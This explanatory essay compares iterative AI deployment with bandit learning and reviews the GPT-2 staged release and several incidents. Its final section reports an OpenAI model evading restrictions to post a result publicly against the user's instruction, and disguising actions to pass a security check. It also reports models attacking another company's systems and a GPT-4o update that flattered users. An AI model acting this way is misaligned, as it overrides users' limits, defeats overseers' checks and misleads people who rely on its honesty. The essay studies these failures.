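# Releasing AI gradually to learn from its failures, and how far the comparison with bandit learning holds

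## How a bandit learner corrects its errors and how a release resembles one of its trials

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and using the lessons of each to make the next one safer. OpenAI and other developers argue that this lets society encounter failures while they are small and correct them before stronger systems arrive. Their argument assumes that people who try things and watch the results will correct mistakes that planning alone would have missed. Statisticians and computer scientists study this kind of learning in a simple mathematical form called the multi-armed bandit problem. They can calculate how much an error reduces the reward and how many trials it takes to correct, and they can state the assumptions behind the calculation. These results apply to AI releases only if the releases satisfy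 the same assumptions, which is a separate question.

Iterative deployment involves a series of systems, while in a staged release the developer gives a single system to a small group first and then to more people in steps. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) credits OpenAI with coining the term "staged release" for GPT-2, an early text-generating model, in a slightly different sense. There it meant releasing a smaller version first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse turned up. Internal deployment is the use of a system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. A rollback withdraws a released version and restores an earlier one. One model can go through all of these. The company's own engineers might use it for some months before it goes to a few thousand customers and then to everybody. If it causes problems, the company rolls it back and applies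 what it learned to the next model.

### The bandit problem

Bandit learning is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of them that look identical but pay out at different average rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version. In each of a number of rounds, a learner picks one option from a fixed set and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that measures how well the option turned out. An option's true worth is the average reward it would give over very many trials, though any single reward may be higher or lower. The learner doesn't know the true worths at the start, and in each round it sees only the reward of the option it picked.

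That restriction makes the problem hard. Much of the early interest came from medical trials, where a doctor prescribes one of several treatments, sees how the patient does, and never finds out how the same patient would have done on another. An investor who buys one stock in the morning, by contrast, can look up the closing prices of all the others in the evening. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts the bandit problem with passive learning, in which the data already exist and the only task is to generalise from them. A bandit learner's decisions determine which rewards it sees, so each choice affects both the reward it receives now and what it learns for later. The option with the highest reward may therefore provide little useful information.

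Regret is the total reward lost, over all trials, by not choosing the best option every time. If the best option is worth μ*, and μ(aₜ) is the worth of the option the learner picks in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

A learner that spends ten rounds on an option worth 0.4, when one worth 0.6 was available, has a regret of 2.

### What it costs to correct an overrated option

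Suppose a learner has two options. Option A is worth 0.6, and the learner knows this from long experience. Option B is worth 0.4, but the learner estimates it at 0.8, perhaps from laboratory tests, a forecast or mere enthusiasm.

Suppose first that the estimate is a frozen proxy, meaning that it guides choices but is never corrected by their true results. The learner then picks B forever, because 0.8 is more than 0.6, and loses 0.2 each round. After 1,000 rounds it is 200 units behind and still losing at the same rate.

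Now let the learner replace the estimate with the average of the rewards it has actually received from B. It will switch to A once that average is below 0.6. Since B's true worth is 0.4, the average can stray by anything less than 0.2 without misleading the learner, so the question is how many trials it takes to get that close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, supplies an answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n trials misses the true worth by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5 per cent, with ε = 0.2, and solving for n gives

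n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.2²) = 3.69 / 0.08 ≈ 46.1

So 47 trials are enough for 95 per cent confidence. The learner loses 47 × 0.2, or about 9 units, during these trials, then moves to A and stops losing. That loss is small compared with one of 200 units that is still growing.

The figure of 47 is cautious in one respect, because Hoeffding's inequality covers any pattern of rewards between 0 and 1, including swings from one extreme to the other. If B gave a reward of exactly 0.4 every time, a single trial would be enough. But the calculation also assumes that the learner fixes the number of trials in advance. If the learner checks after every trial and stops when the results look bad, the number of trials depends on the rewards, and the simple formula no longer applies. Slivkins deals with this by widening the margin of error until it holds in every round at once. For a run of 1,000 rounds,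 the margin after n trials becomes √(2 ln 1000 / n). The learner would then need about 346 trials to rule B out, losing roughly 69 units of reward, which is much more than 9 but still well short of 200.

The learner's speed of correction also depends on how much weight it gives its first estimate. If it treats the estimate of 0.8 as if it summarized 200 earlier trials, it will need about 200 real ones before its combined estimate drops to 0.6. The frozen proxy is the limiting case, in which the first estimate has infinite weight and no run of bad results can change it.

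### Why an underrated option stays underrated

So far the learner has overrated an option, and trying the option corrects that error. An underrated option stays underrated if the learner never tries it. Suppose there is also an option C, truly worth 0.9, which the learner rates at 0.5. Because it rates A at 0.6, the learner picks A and learns nothing about C. Its two estimates stay the same, so it keeps picking A and forgoes 0.3 a round indefinitely. That is a bigger loss than the frozen proxy caused with B, even though this learner uses every result it gets.

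Organisation theorists call this the hot stove effect: someone who burns a hand once avoids the stove and so never learns that it is usually cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used it to explain why people and institutions seem averse to risk and change. They argued that the way people and institutions collect experience could produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to temperament.

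*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect does not require complete avoidance. In one example, an option has a true average of zero. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero, but only one more if they averaged below. After a first average of +1, the ten extra samples bring the expected overall average down to 1/6, whereas after −1 the single extra sample brings it up only to −2/3. Across many such learners, nearly 59 per cent end up underestimating the option, even though each one simply averages its samples. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so it is mainly a problem for short records, such as those of a new technology.

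Bad luck alone can leave a learner stuck with the worse option. Suppose one option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and a learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the better average. If the better option fails on its only trial and the worse one succeeds, the learner never tries the better option again, because its average stays at zero and the other's can never fall that low. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Being more pessimistic about every option does not help. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) found that groups of pessimistic learners got stuck about as readily as unbiased ones.

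In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) model crowds of users who each experiment a little for private reasons, such as people who try several ways of prompting an AI and share what they find. In their model, these private experiments typically don't provide enough exploration. The crowd still has some chance of settling on the worse option for good, and they conclude that someone outside it has to drive exploration. However, learners that always pick the apparent best option can do well under some conditions, for instance when successive choices arise in sufficiently varied circumstances, because the variety leads them to try different options.

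The standard remedy is to rate each option optimistically, at the highest value that the evidence still leaves plausible. This value is the option's average plus a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate, and statisticians call it an upper confidence bound. With the 95 per cent formula from the 47-trial example, an option that has averaged 0.5 over 20 trials has a margin of 0.30 and a bound of 0.80. The learner therefore tries it again, despite its lower average, in preference to an option well established at 0.6. If the average stays at 0.5, the bound falls below 0.6 after about 185 trials and the learner stops choosing the option, by then with good reason. If the option's true value is 0.9, its average rises and the learner keeps choosing it. An option with no trials has the widest margin, so the learner tries it early. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) explains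 that optimism about a bad option fades quickly, while optimism about a good one leads to little regret.

Optimism here is a rule about what to try next, not a belief that new things are good. It sends the learner towards the options it knows least about. In a slot-machine problem this is harmless, because a trial can't return less than zero.

### A release as a trial

When the bandit model is applied to AI, an option is an AI model together with its safeguards, which are the requests it refuses, the monitoring around it and the limits on who may use it. Each release is a trial. The reward is the release's net effect on society, and the learner is the developer, the regulators and the public combined. Keeping last year's system in service is also an option, and corresponds roughly to A. A company that judged a model safe from its own tests and never looked at what customers did with it would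 be relying on a frozen proxy.

On this reading, release exposes overconfidence but not needless caution. If a developer shelves a system that would have done no harm, or a regulator insists on a safeguard that prevents nothing, no incident occurs to reveal the mistake. Advocates of release can point to this asymmetry, and economists have reached a similar idea by another route. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that only adoption can produce a sign of harm, and that if AI is harmful, wider adoption makes such a sign more likely. Suppose regulators initially put the probability that AI is harmful at 20 per cent. If adoption reaches half its full extent and no harm appears, the probability falls to about 11 per cent, whereas if nobody adopts AI, it stays at 20 per cent.

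Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, applies the same rule to two rival technologies. When everyone adopts one and no harm appears, its estimated risk drops to zero, while the estimate for the neglected rival stays the same. Nuclear power is one of the paper's historical cases. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water ones and probably better safety prospects, but navies chose the light-water design for submarines. Private investment followed, and other designs fell behind. This case is as much about head starts as about false beliefs, but it shows how little people may learn about a technology they don't adopt.

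How much the asymmetry matters depends on whether release is the only way to learn about harm. Gans contrasts this assumption with work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, in which evidence of harm arrives with time whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Gans calls that "lab learning", and under it the argument for releasing early in order to learn disappears. AI allows some of both. Developers get evidence from testing and internal deployment before release, so an unreleased model is not quite an untried slot machine. Gans expects developers to learn more from release because laboratory work can detect direct effects but may miss those that emerge once people change their behaviour, for example if students stop studying because a chatbot can write their essays.

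This comparison does not describe how AI companies decide what to release, but some researchers have drawn it explicitly for related problems. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) treats the staged release of ordinary software as a bandit problem. A firm gives an update to a random share of users, compares them with users who did not get it, and uses the difference to set the next share. The firm chooses a budget for total losses beforehand, and the algorithm expands the release as fast as it can while keeping the probability of exceeding that budget below a set limit. The method requires a control group and assumes that what happens to one user does not depend on who else has the update. Both conditions are hard to meet when studying how a widely used AI model affects a whole society.

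*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the closest explicit link between bandit learning and the release of AI and similar technologies. It models a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. The paper mentions the bandit framework only to say that its own problem is substantially more general, but some of what it adds is directly relevant to AI. Unlike a gambler, who can leave a slot machine at any moment and sees each payout immediately, the firm can never scale the technology back down, and some side effects may appear only after enough time has passed, however widely the technology is used.

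### Six conditions

A release can correct errors the way a bandit trial does only if six conditions hold. Slivkins states some of them as formal assumptions. Others seem too obvious to state when the subject is slot machines.

1. The learner sees results truthfully. A gambler can count the coins. After a release, somebody has to notice a harm and trace it to the system that caused it. If the records leave out 0.3 units of harm per trial, option B, truly worth 0.4, appears to be worth 0.7 and beats A. More trials then make matters worse, because they increase the learner's confidence in the wrong number.

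2. Results arrive before the next choice. If each result takes 100 rounds to come in, the learner goes on picking B for 100 rounds after the decisive trial, and the bill of 9 units rises by another 20. A lag does not stop the learner from correcting the error, but it does let the loss build up in the meantime.

3. Trials give separate evidence. Hoeffding's inequality counts independent observations. If rewards came in batches of ten that always rose and fell together, it would take 470 trials to learn what 47 separate ones could teach. Releases from different companies look like separate trials, but they may share training data, methods and blind spots.

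4. Options stay alike from round to round. In the basic model an option's rewards follow the same pattern every time the learner picks it, so old results remain good evidence. Iterative deployment breaks this by design, since each system is more capable than the last. There are bandit models for changing options. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) studies options whose rewards depend on how often the learner has already picked them, and notes that where rewards change only within limits, adapted versions of the common methods still come with strong guarantees. The difficulty is in knowing the limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) has a compact way of expressing what is at stake for AI: when capability grows by an amount ΔF, safety knowledge keeps a fraction exp(−d × ΔF) of its value, where d measures how badly lessons transfer. If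 d × ΔF is 0.1, about 90 per cent of the old knowledge carries over. If it is 3, only 5 per cent does.

5. No single trial ends the process. The plan to spend 47 trials on B presupposes a learner that is still in the game after each of them, and rewards that cannot fall below zero guarantee it. Where a trial can be catastrophic, one response is to move the learning elsewhere. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* separates exploration steps, in which the learner observes an option's reward and its risk but collects no payoff, from deployment steps, in which it collects the payoff without observing it.

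6. Whoever chooses responds to the losses. A bandit learner picks the option, receives the reward and bears the regret. With AI these roles fall to different people. The developer mostly decides what to release, and much of the harm may land on others. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this in their model, where the firm may not fully count harms to wider society or may take a disproportionate share of the gains. Suppose A is worth 0.6 to everyone, while B is worth 0.4 to society but 0.7 to the company that sells it. A company that knows all these numbers perfectly, and looks only to its own return, will pick B in every round, exactly as the frozen proxy did. Further trials will not change its mind, because from where it stands there is no error to correct. Customers, courts or regulators then have to force the change, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the regulator never knows more about the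 technology than the firm does.

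## The case for releasing AI systems gradually

The case for iterative deployment combines five claims, and a reader can accept some without the rest. The first is that developers cannot predict from pre-release tests how people will use a system. The second is that developers can learn from small-scale failures with limited harm. The third is that lessons from one system carry over to the next. The fourth is that society needs time to adapt to each new level of capability. The fifth is that holding a system back also has downsides. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made all five claims in a series of documents since 2019, and scholars outside the AI companies have reached several of them in other ways.

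### What developers learn from release

The claim about testing has the best evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives several examples. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in validation it was partly relying on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

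OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes similar surprises about misuse. In June 2020 the company began giving outside developers access to its text-generating models, including GPT-3. Its staff had prepared mainly for risks such as political propaganda and malicious code, but they later stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also initially capped the length of the model's output, because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved long articles, but a pilot study found that such limits hardly affected how often users broke the rules. All this evidence comes from misuse that OpenAI detected, and the company itself asks what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

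Releasing a model helps to reveal rare failures partly because it produces many more conversations than testing does. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up even one failure. A trial release that produces 100,000 conversations will almost certainly reveal the problem, after about ten failures in total. A full release with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 failures on the first day. This is a reason to keep a release small until it stops revealing new problems. OpenAI started both GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT as private trials. The calculation holds only if the test and the release involve the same kind of use. A million short test conversations would reveal nothing about a chatbot that fails only in long ones.

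OpenAI extended the point about small failures to the whole course of AI development in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems first would minimize situations in which there is only one chance to get things right.

For that to work, lessons from the weaker systems have to remain useful. In one example from the 2022 document, OpenAI built classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to detect content that broke its rules, such as harassment. It then used them to filter its models' training text. The company admitted that it had been less strict about toxic training text for GPT-3, which it had considered an internal research project. A filter like this probably transfers well, since harassment looks much the same whichever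 model writes it. It is harder to know whether lessons about a chatbot's manners help predict how a later system will behave when it works unsupervised for days.

### Time to adapt and the cost of waiting

Gradual release is also meant to help the rest of society learn. In the 2023 document, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low. *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), compares this with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies developed seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

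However, the need for time to adapt does not by itself favour early release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has discussed "adaptation buffers" on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and when it becomes widely accessible, and Toner argues that society needs this time to build resilience against misuse. OpenAI holds that people adapt by using the technology, whereas on Toner's account some of the adapting has to happen before most people can use it. The two views are compatible if a developer shows what a system can do and then widens access slowly, but they conflict if it releases the system to everyone at once.

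Society may also be unable to keep up with new AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* identifies speed as the one critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, and notes that societies took millennia to become resilient to fire. If a new system arrives every few months and a new law takes several years, each release adds to the backlog of systems the law has yet to address, even if each is only a small step beyond the last.

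The argument that waiting can do harm is clearest in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model that can find software flaws is useful to the people who fix those flaws. If developers make their models useless for this task, defenders lose the tool, while determined attackers can train their own. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the most advanced AI can help secure critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. This supports giving defenders access first, a form of staged release, more than it supports giving everyone access on the same day. OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity plan rejects both unrestricted release and confining such capabilities to a few selected organizations.

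### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

OpenAI started with a different argument. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it held back the full model because it feared malicious uses and released a much smaller one. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 per cent of the full size, and in May OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release. A version about a quarter of the full size followed, and then one about half the full size. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said in August that the full model would probably come out within a few months, but that misuse of the half-size version or findings from research partners could change the plan. The full model came out in November.

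By 2025 OpenAI considered the thinking behind its GPT-2 decision outdated. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes two views of how AGI might arrive. In a "discontinuous world", AI goes suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only rehearse for that moment, so they treat present systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI gives the GPT-2 decision as an example. In a "continuous world", the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

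In the same statement, OpenAI warns against assuming that AI systems will be aligned (that they will act as people intend) by default, because insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A series of systems can become steadily more useful while the ways they fail change abruptly, for instance when a new training method replaces an old one. OpenAI also anticipates cases in which it would restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools and technologies that the model had developed.

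For *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) interviewed Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative about the statement. Trager said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and each changes little, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next. Continuity is partly a matter of choice, because a company whose models improve steadily in the laboratory can still present the public with a large jump if it waits long enough between releases.

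OpenAI's statements in 2026 put more weight on slowing down. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still argues that society needs to contend with each successive level of capability, but adds that the company also has to make the systems themselves safe. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that could help coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed. In July, after problems with a long-running model used only by OpenAI's own staff, the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

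In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that if development continues on its current path, the systems of the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jumps that large are compatible with a case for release based on small steps only if OpenAI can divide them into releases small enough to learn from, or slow down until it can. Three days later, Lehane committed OpenAI to slowing or stopping the development or deployment of systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard.

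### Was the caution over GPT-2 a mistake?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and first author of its 2022 lessons, objected to the 2025 account of GPT-2. Nolan reports that Brundage was closely involved in discussions of the release and called it entirely consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage said that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

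The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* quotes an OpenAI paper from that August, which explains that staggered releases allow time to analyse risks and to use findings from smaller models in decisions about larger ones. This describes iterative deployment without using the term. However, OpenAI adopted the staged plan only in May, three months after it first withheld the model. In his 2026 essay, Altman partly resolves the disagreement by saying that nervousness about GPT-2 led the company to discover iterative deployment. But he also calls the nervousness "a misplaced worry", so he and Brundage still disagree about whether the caution was justified.

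Outsiders disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI should withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for releasing it, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company's decision. Later evidence partly supported the critics. *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, so withholding it could not have kept it from capable people for long. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but acknowledged that the company could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

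A precaution can be sensible and still turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose that society loses 1 unit of benefit if a model is delayed for nine months, and that immediate release has a 10 per cent chance of causing 50 units of harm, which the delay would prevent. The delay is worthwhile because it prevents 5 units of harm on average, more than the 1 unit of benefit lost. Yet nine times out of ten, immediate release would have caused no harm. The case for delaying GPT-2 may have been much weaker than in this example, but the absence of misuse is not enough to show that it was.

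The dispute matters because it affects how much evidence of danger a developer should need before holding back the next system. If OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was a mistake caused by a false theory, the company has learned to demand more evidence before it delays a release. If it was an early success of iterative deployment, caution under uncertainty is part of the method. Brundage feared that the 2025 statement was setting up a burden of proof under which the company would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. One case can't support such a rule, especially if lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". GPT-2 wrote a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, so the limited damage from its release is very weak evidence about the risks of a system that can break into computers.

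### Trial and error outside the AI companies

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for trial and error. He contrasted anticipation, in which authorities try to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, in which a society builds up its capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and learns from them. Wildavsky objected to rules that forbid any trial without a prior guarantee against error, because people often discover what is safe only by trying it. New technologies also remove old dangers, so a society that blocks them may suffer harm that they would have prevented. Wildavsky still saw a place for anticipation where people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it. His argument therefore doesn't support early release in every case, since developers already anticipate some AI dangers, such as help with making pathogens.

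Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI, which they expect to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves fast. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, then change how they hired, trained and organized workers. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

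OpenAI's 2025 statement bases the claim about adaptation on AI improving in steady steps, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor base it on slow uptake, which could give society time even if a model's abilities jumped overnight. Their evidence on uptake is old for such a fast-moving field. By August 2026 OpenAI was citing more than a billion users, although that count does not measure how much of their work they have handed over to AI. A more serious problem is that slow uptake offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal can start using a new model the day it is released, without the years a hospital may need to rearrange its procedures.

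Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single point of control, while resilience spreads defences across society. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely mainly on mail filters, browser protections and staff training, because a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief. This argument supports strengthening defences whatever developers release, but it supports early release only if that makes the defences improve faster.

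They are also optimistic about avoiding catastrophic failures, for reasons drawn from ordinary engineering. They argue that a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before an organization lets it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole the paperclips or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars developed in roughly this way. Each improvement let companies drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but safety concerns limited each expansion, so the process took more than two decades. Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind.

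This reasoning assumes that a system's faults will show in the early, low-stakes trials. A deceptive system could behave well until it had acquired enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address with tests, monitoring and other AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, traces the main disagreement to a more basic assumption by OpenAI, that AI will remain a "mere tool" under human direction. Early trials, which are good evidence about a tool, are weaker evidence about a system that can tell when it is being tested.

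Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, is optimistic for a more commercial reason. Mowshowitz quotes his view that OpenAI paused training in August 2026 out of rational self-interest. Saxe argues that no company wants models that regularly break out of their containers, sabotage their own usefulness and expose it to lawsuits, so he sees the pause as a sign that the system works. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for the pause, but replies that the company had long been less cautious than even its own interests required. Self-interest may also give a company little reason to address faults that mainly hurt others.

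### Which conditions each claim needs

The five claims depend on different parts of the comparison with a bandit learner.

The claim that tests cannot foresee real use depends only on truthful results. The claim that developers can learn from small failures with little harm depends on three more conditions. Results must arrive before the next decision, so a developer has to wait for reports of failures in a trial release before it widens access. No single failure can be large enough to end the process. The people deciding on releases must also respond to the losses, including those that fall on users. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

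Lessons carry over from one release to the next only if successive systems stay sufficiently alike and each release supplies separate evidence. OpenAI's own caveat and Pachocki's forecast both give reason to doubt that the systems will stay sufficiently alike.

When society is the learner, how well it adapts depends mainly on timing, because laws, habits and defences have to change before the next system makes them obsolete. People also need to see what is harming them, or they will adapt to the wrong thing.

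Withholding a useful system means losing the good it would do, even if its release would teach nobody anything, so this argument for release does not depend entirely on the bandit model. Some advocates go further and argue that developers should release systems because developers who are too cautious never find out that they are. That argument is safe only where no single release can end the process of trial and error.

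## What releases have revealed and how the faults were repaired

Past releases can partly test the claim that developers learn from small failures and then fix them. Three cases have enough published detail to follow from the first tests to the repair: an OpenAI model that only the company's own staff could use, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within a week, and Waymo's driverless taxis. In all three, the developer tested the system beforehand, but use revealed a fault that the tests had missed. It is harder to establish whether the repairs lasted, and some of the repairs that outsiders could check did not last.

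### OpenAI's long-running model

By May 2026 OpenAI had a general-purpose model that could work on a single problem for very long periods without supervision. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old problem in geometry, and some of the company's staff were using it under monitoring. They then saw behaviour that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, the task's instructions called for posting a result publicly, but the user had told the model to report only on an internal channel. The model spent about an hour finding a gap in the barrier that should have prevented public posting, and then posted the result. Another time, it disguised part of what it was doing so that an automatic security check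 would let it through.

The tests missed this partly because OpenAI had built them for models that work in shorter stretches. Many of its safety controls checked only one action at a time, but over hours or days a model can take steps that each look acceptable and together produce something no user would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so it also trained them to retain instructions better. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it until the user has looked at what the model is doing. The company then tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then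 restored limited access. The company gives no dates for the pause, but when it published its account on 20 July, access had been back for several weeks and it had seen no serious breach.

The evidence that the repair worked is thin. OpenAI chose the cases, ran the replay and graded the results, and it published no counts. One miss that it rated as minor was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, had the command not timed out. The replays also varied from run to run, so the model might have behaved better the second time by luck, which is more likely with a small set of cases. If there were 30 cases, for illustration, safeguards that let through a severe failure in one case out of ten would still show no severe failures about 4 per cent of the time.

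A bigger problem is that the replay covered kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. Good results on those are weak evidence that a model will avoid unfamiliar failures, and training against known failures can also teach a model to hide them. OpenAI does report that better performance on the new tests went together with safer behaviour in real use. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders can't see the figures behind it.

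As far as OpenAI has reported, the repair held for this model, but some of the company's other models attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying that it paused training in August because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

The pause also could not take back what the model had already published. The model had posted its result as an entry in an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and a run of later record-setting entries built on it. In this case the leaked idea was useful and did no obvious harm.

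### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI has given exact dates for its repair of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it aimed to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release. The new version generally did well in offline tests, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.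 OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release checks tested for sycophancy. It gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the new version.

This is awkward for the case for gradual release, because OpenAI did run a small trial first. The trial was misleading because it measured how much people liked the model's replies, and people often like flattery. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70 per cent of candid answers and 75 per cent of flattering ones. With 10,000 ratings of each, that gap is about eight times the typical chance variation, so the test would almost certainly favour flattery. More ratings would only make the company surer of the wrong conclusion, as with the bandit learner whose records leave out part of the harm.

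Users' ratings had favoured the update in the A/B test, and similar ratings had also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning with several sources of reward, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter of OpenAI's two post-mortems, attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback.

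OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had realized that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, at a time when 500 million people were using the product each week.

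Full release revealed in two days what the trial had missed. In explanation, OpenAI says only that it was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and it thanks the people who spoke up. The form of the feedback probably mattered more than the number of users. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate one reply at a time, but in words they can describe a pattern across many replies and object to compliments they enjoyed. If that is right, OpenAI could also have caught the fault in a small trial by asking participants what they thought of the model. The company has since said that it plans to add a stage to some releases in which volunteers give direct feedback, and that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

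The rollback removed what the update had added, but not any sycophancy that the previous version already had, and OpenAI's earlier discussions suggest that it had some. Both post-mortems appeared within about a week of the release, too early to show whether the new checks kept the fault out of later models. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. No one measured how five days of bad advice affected them.

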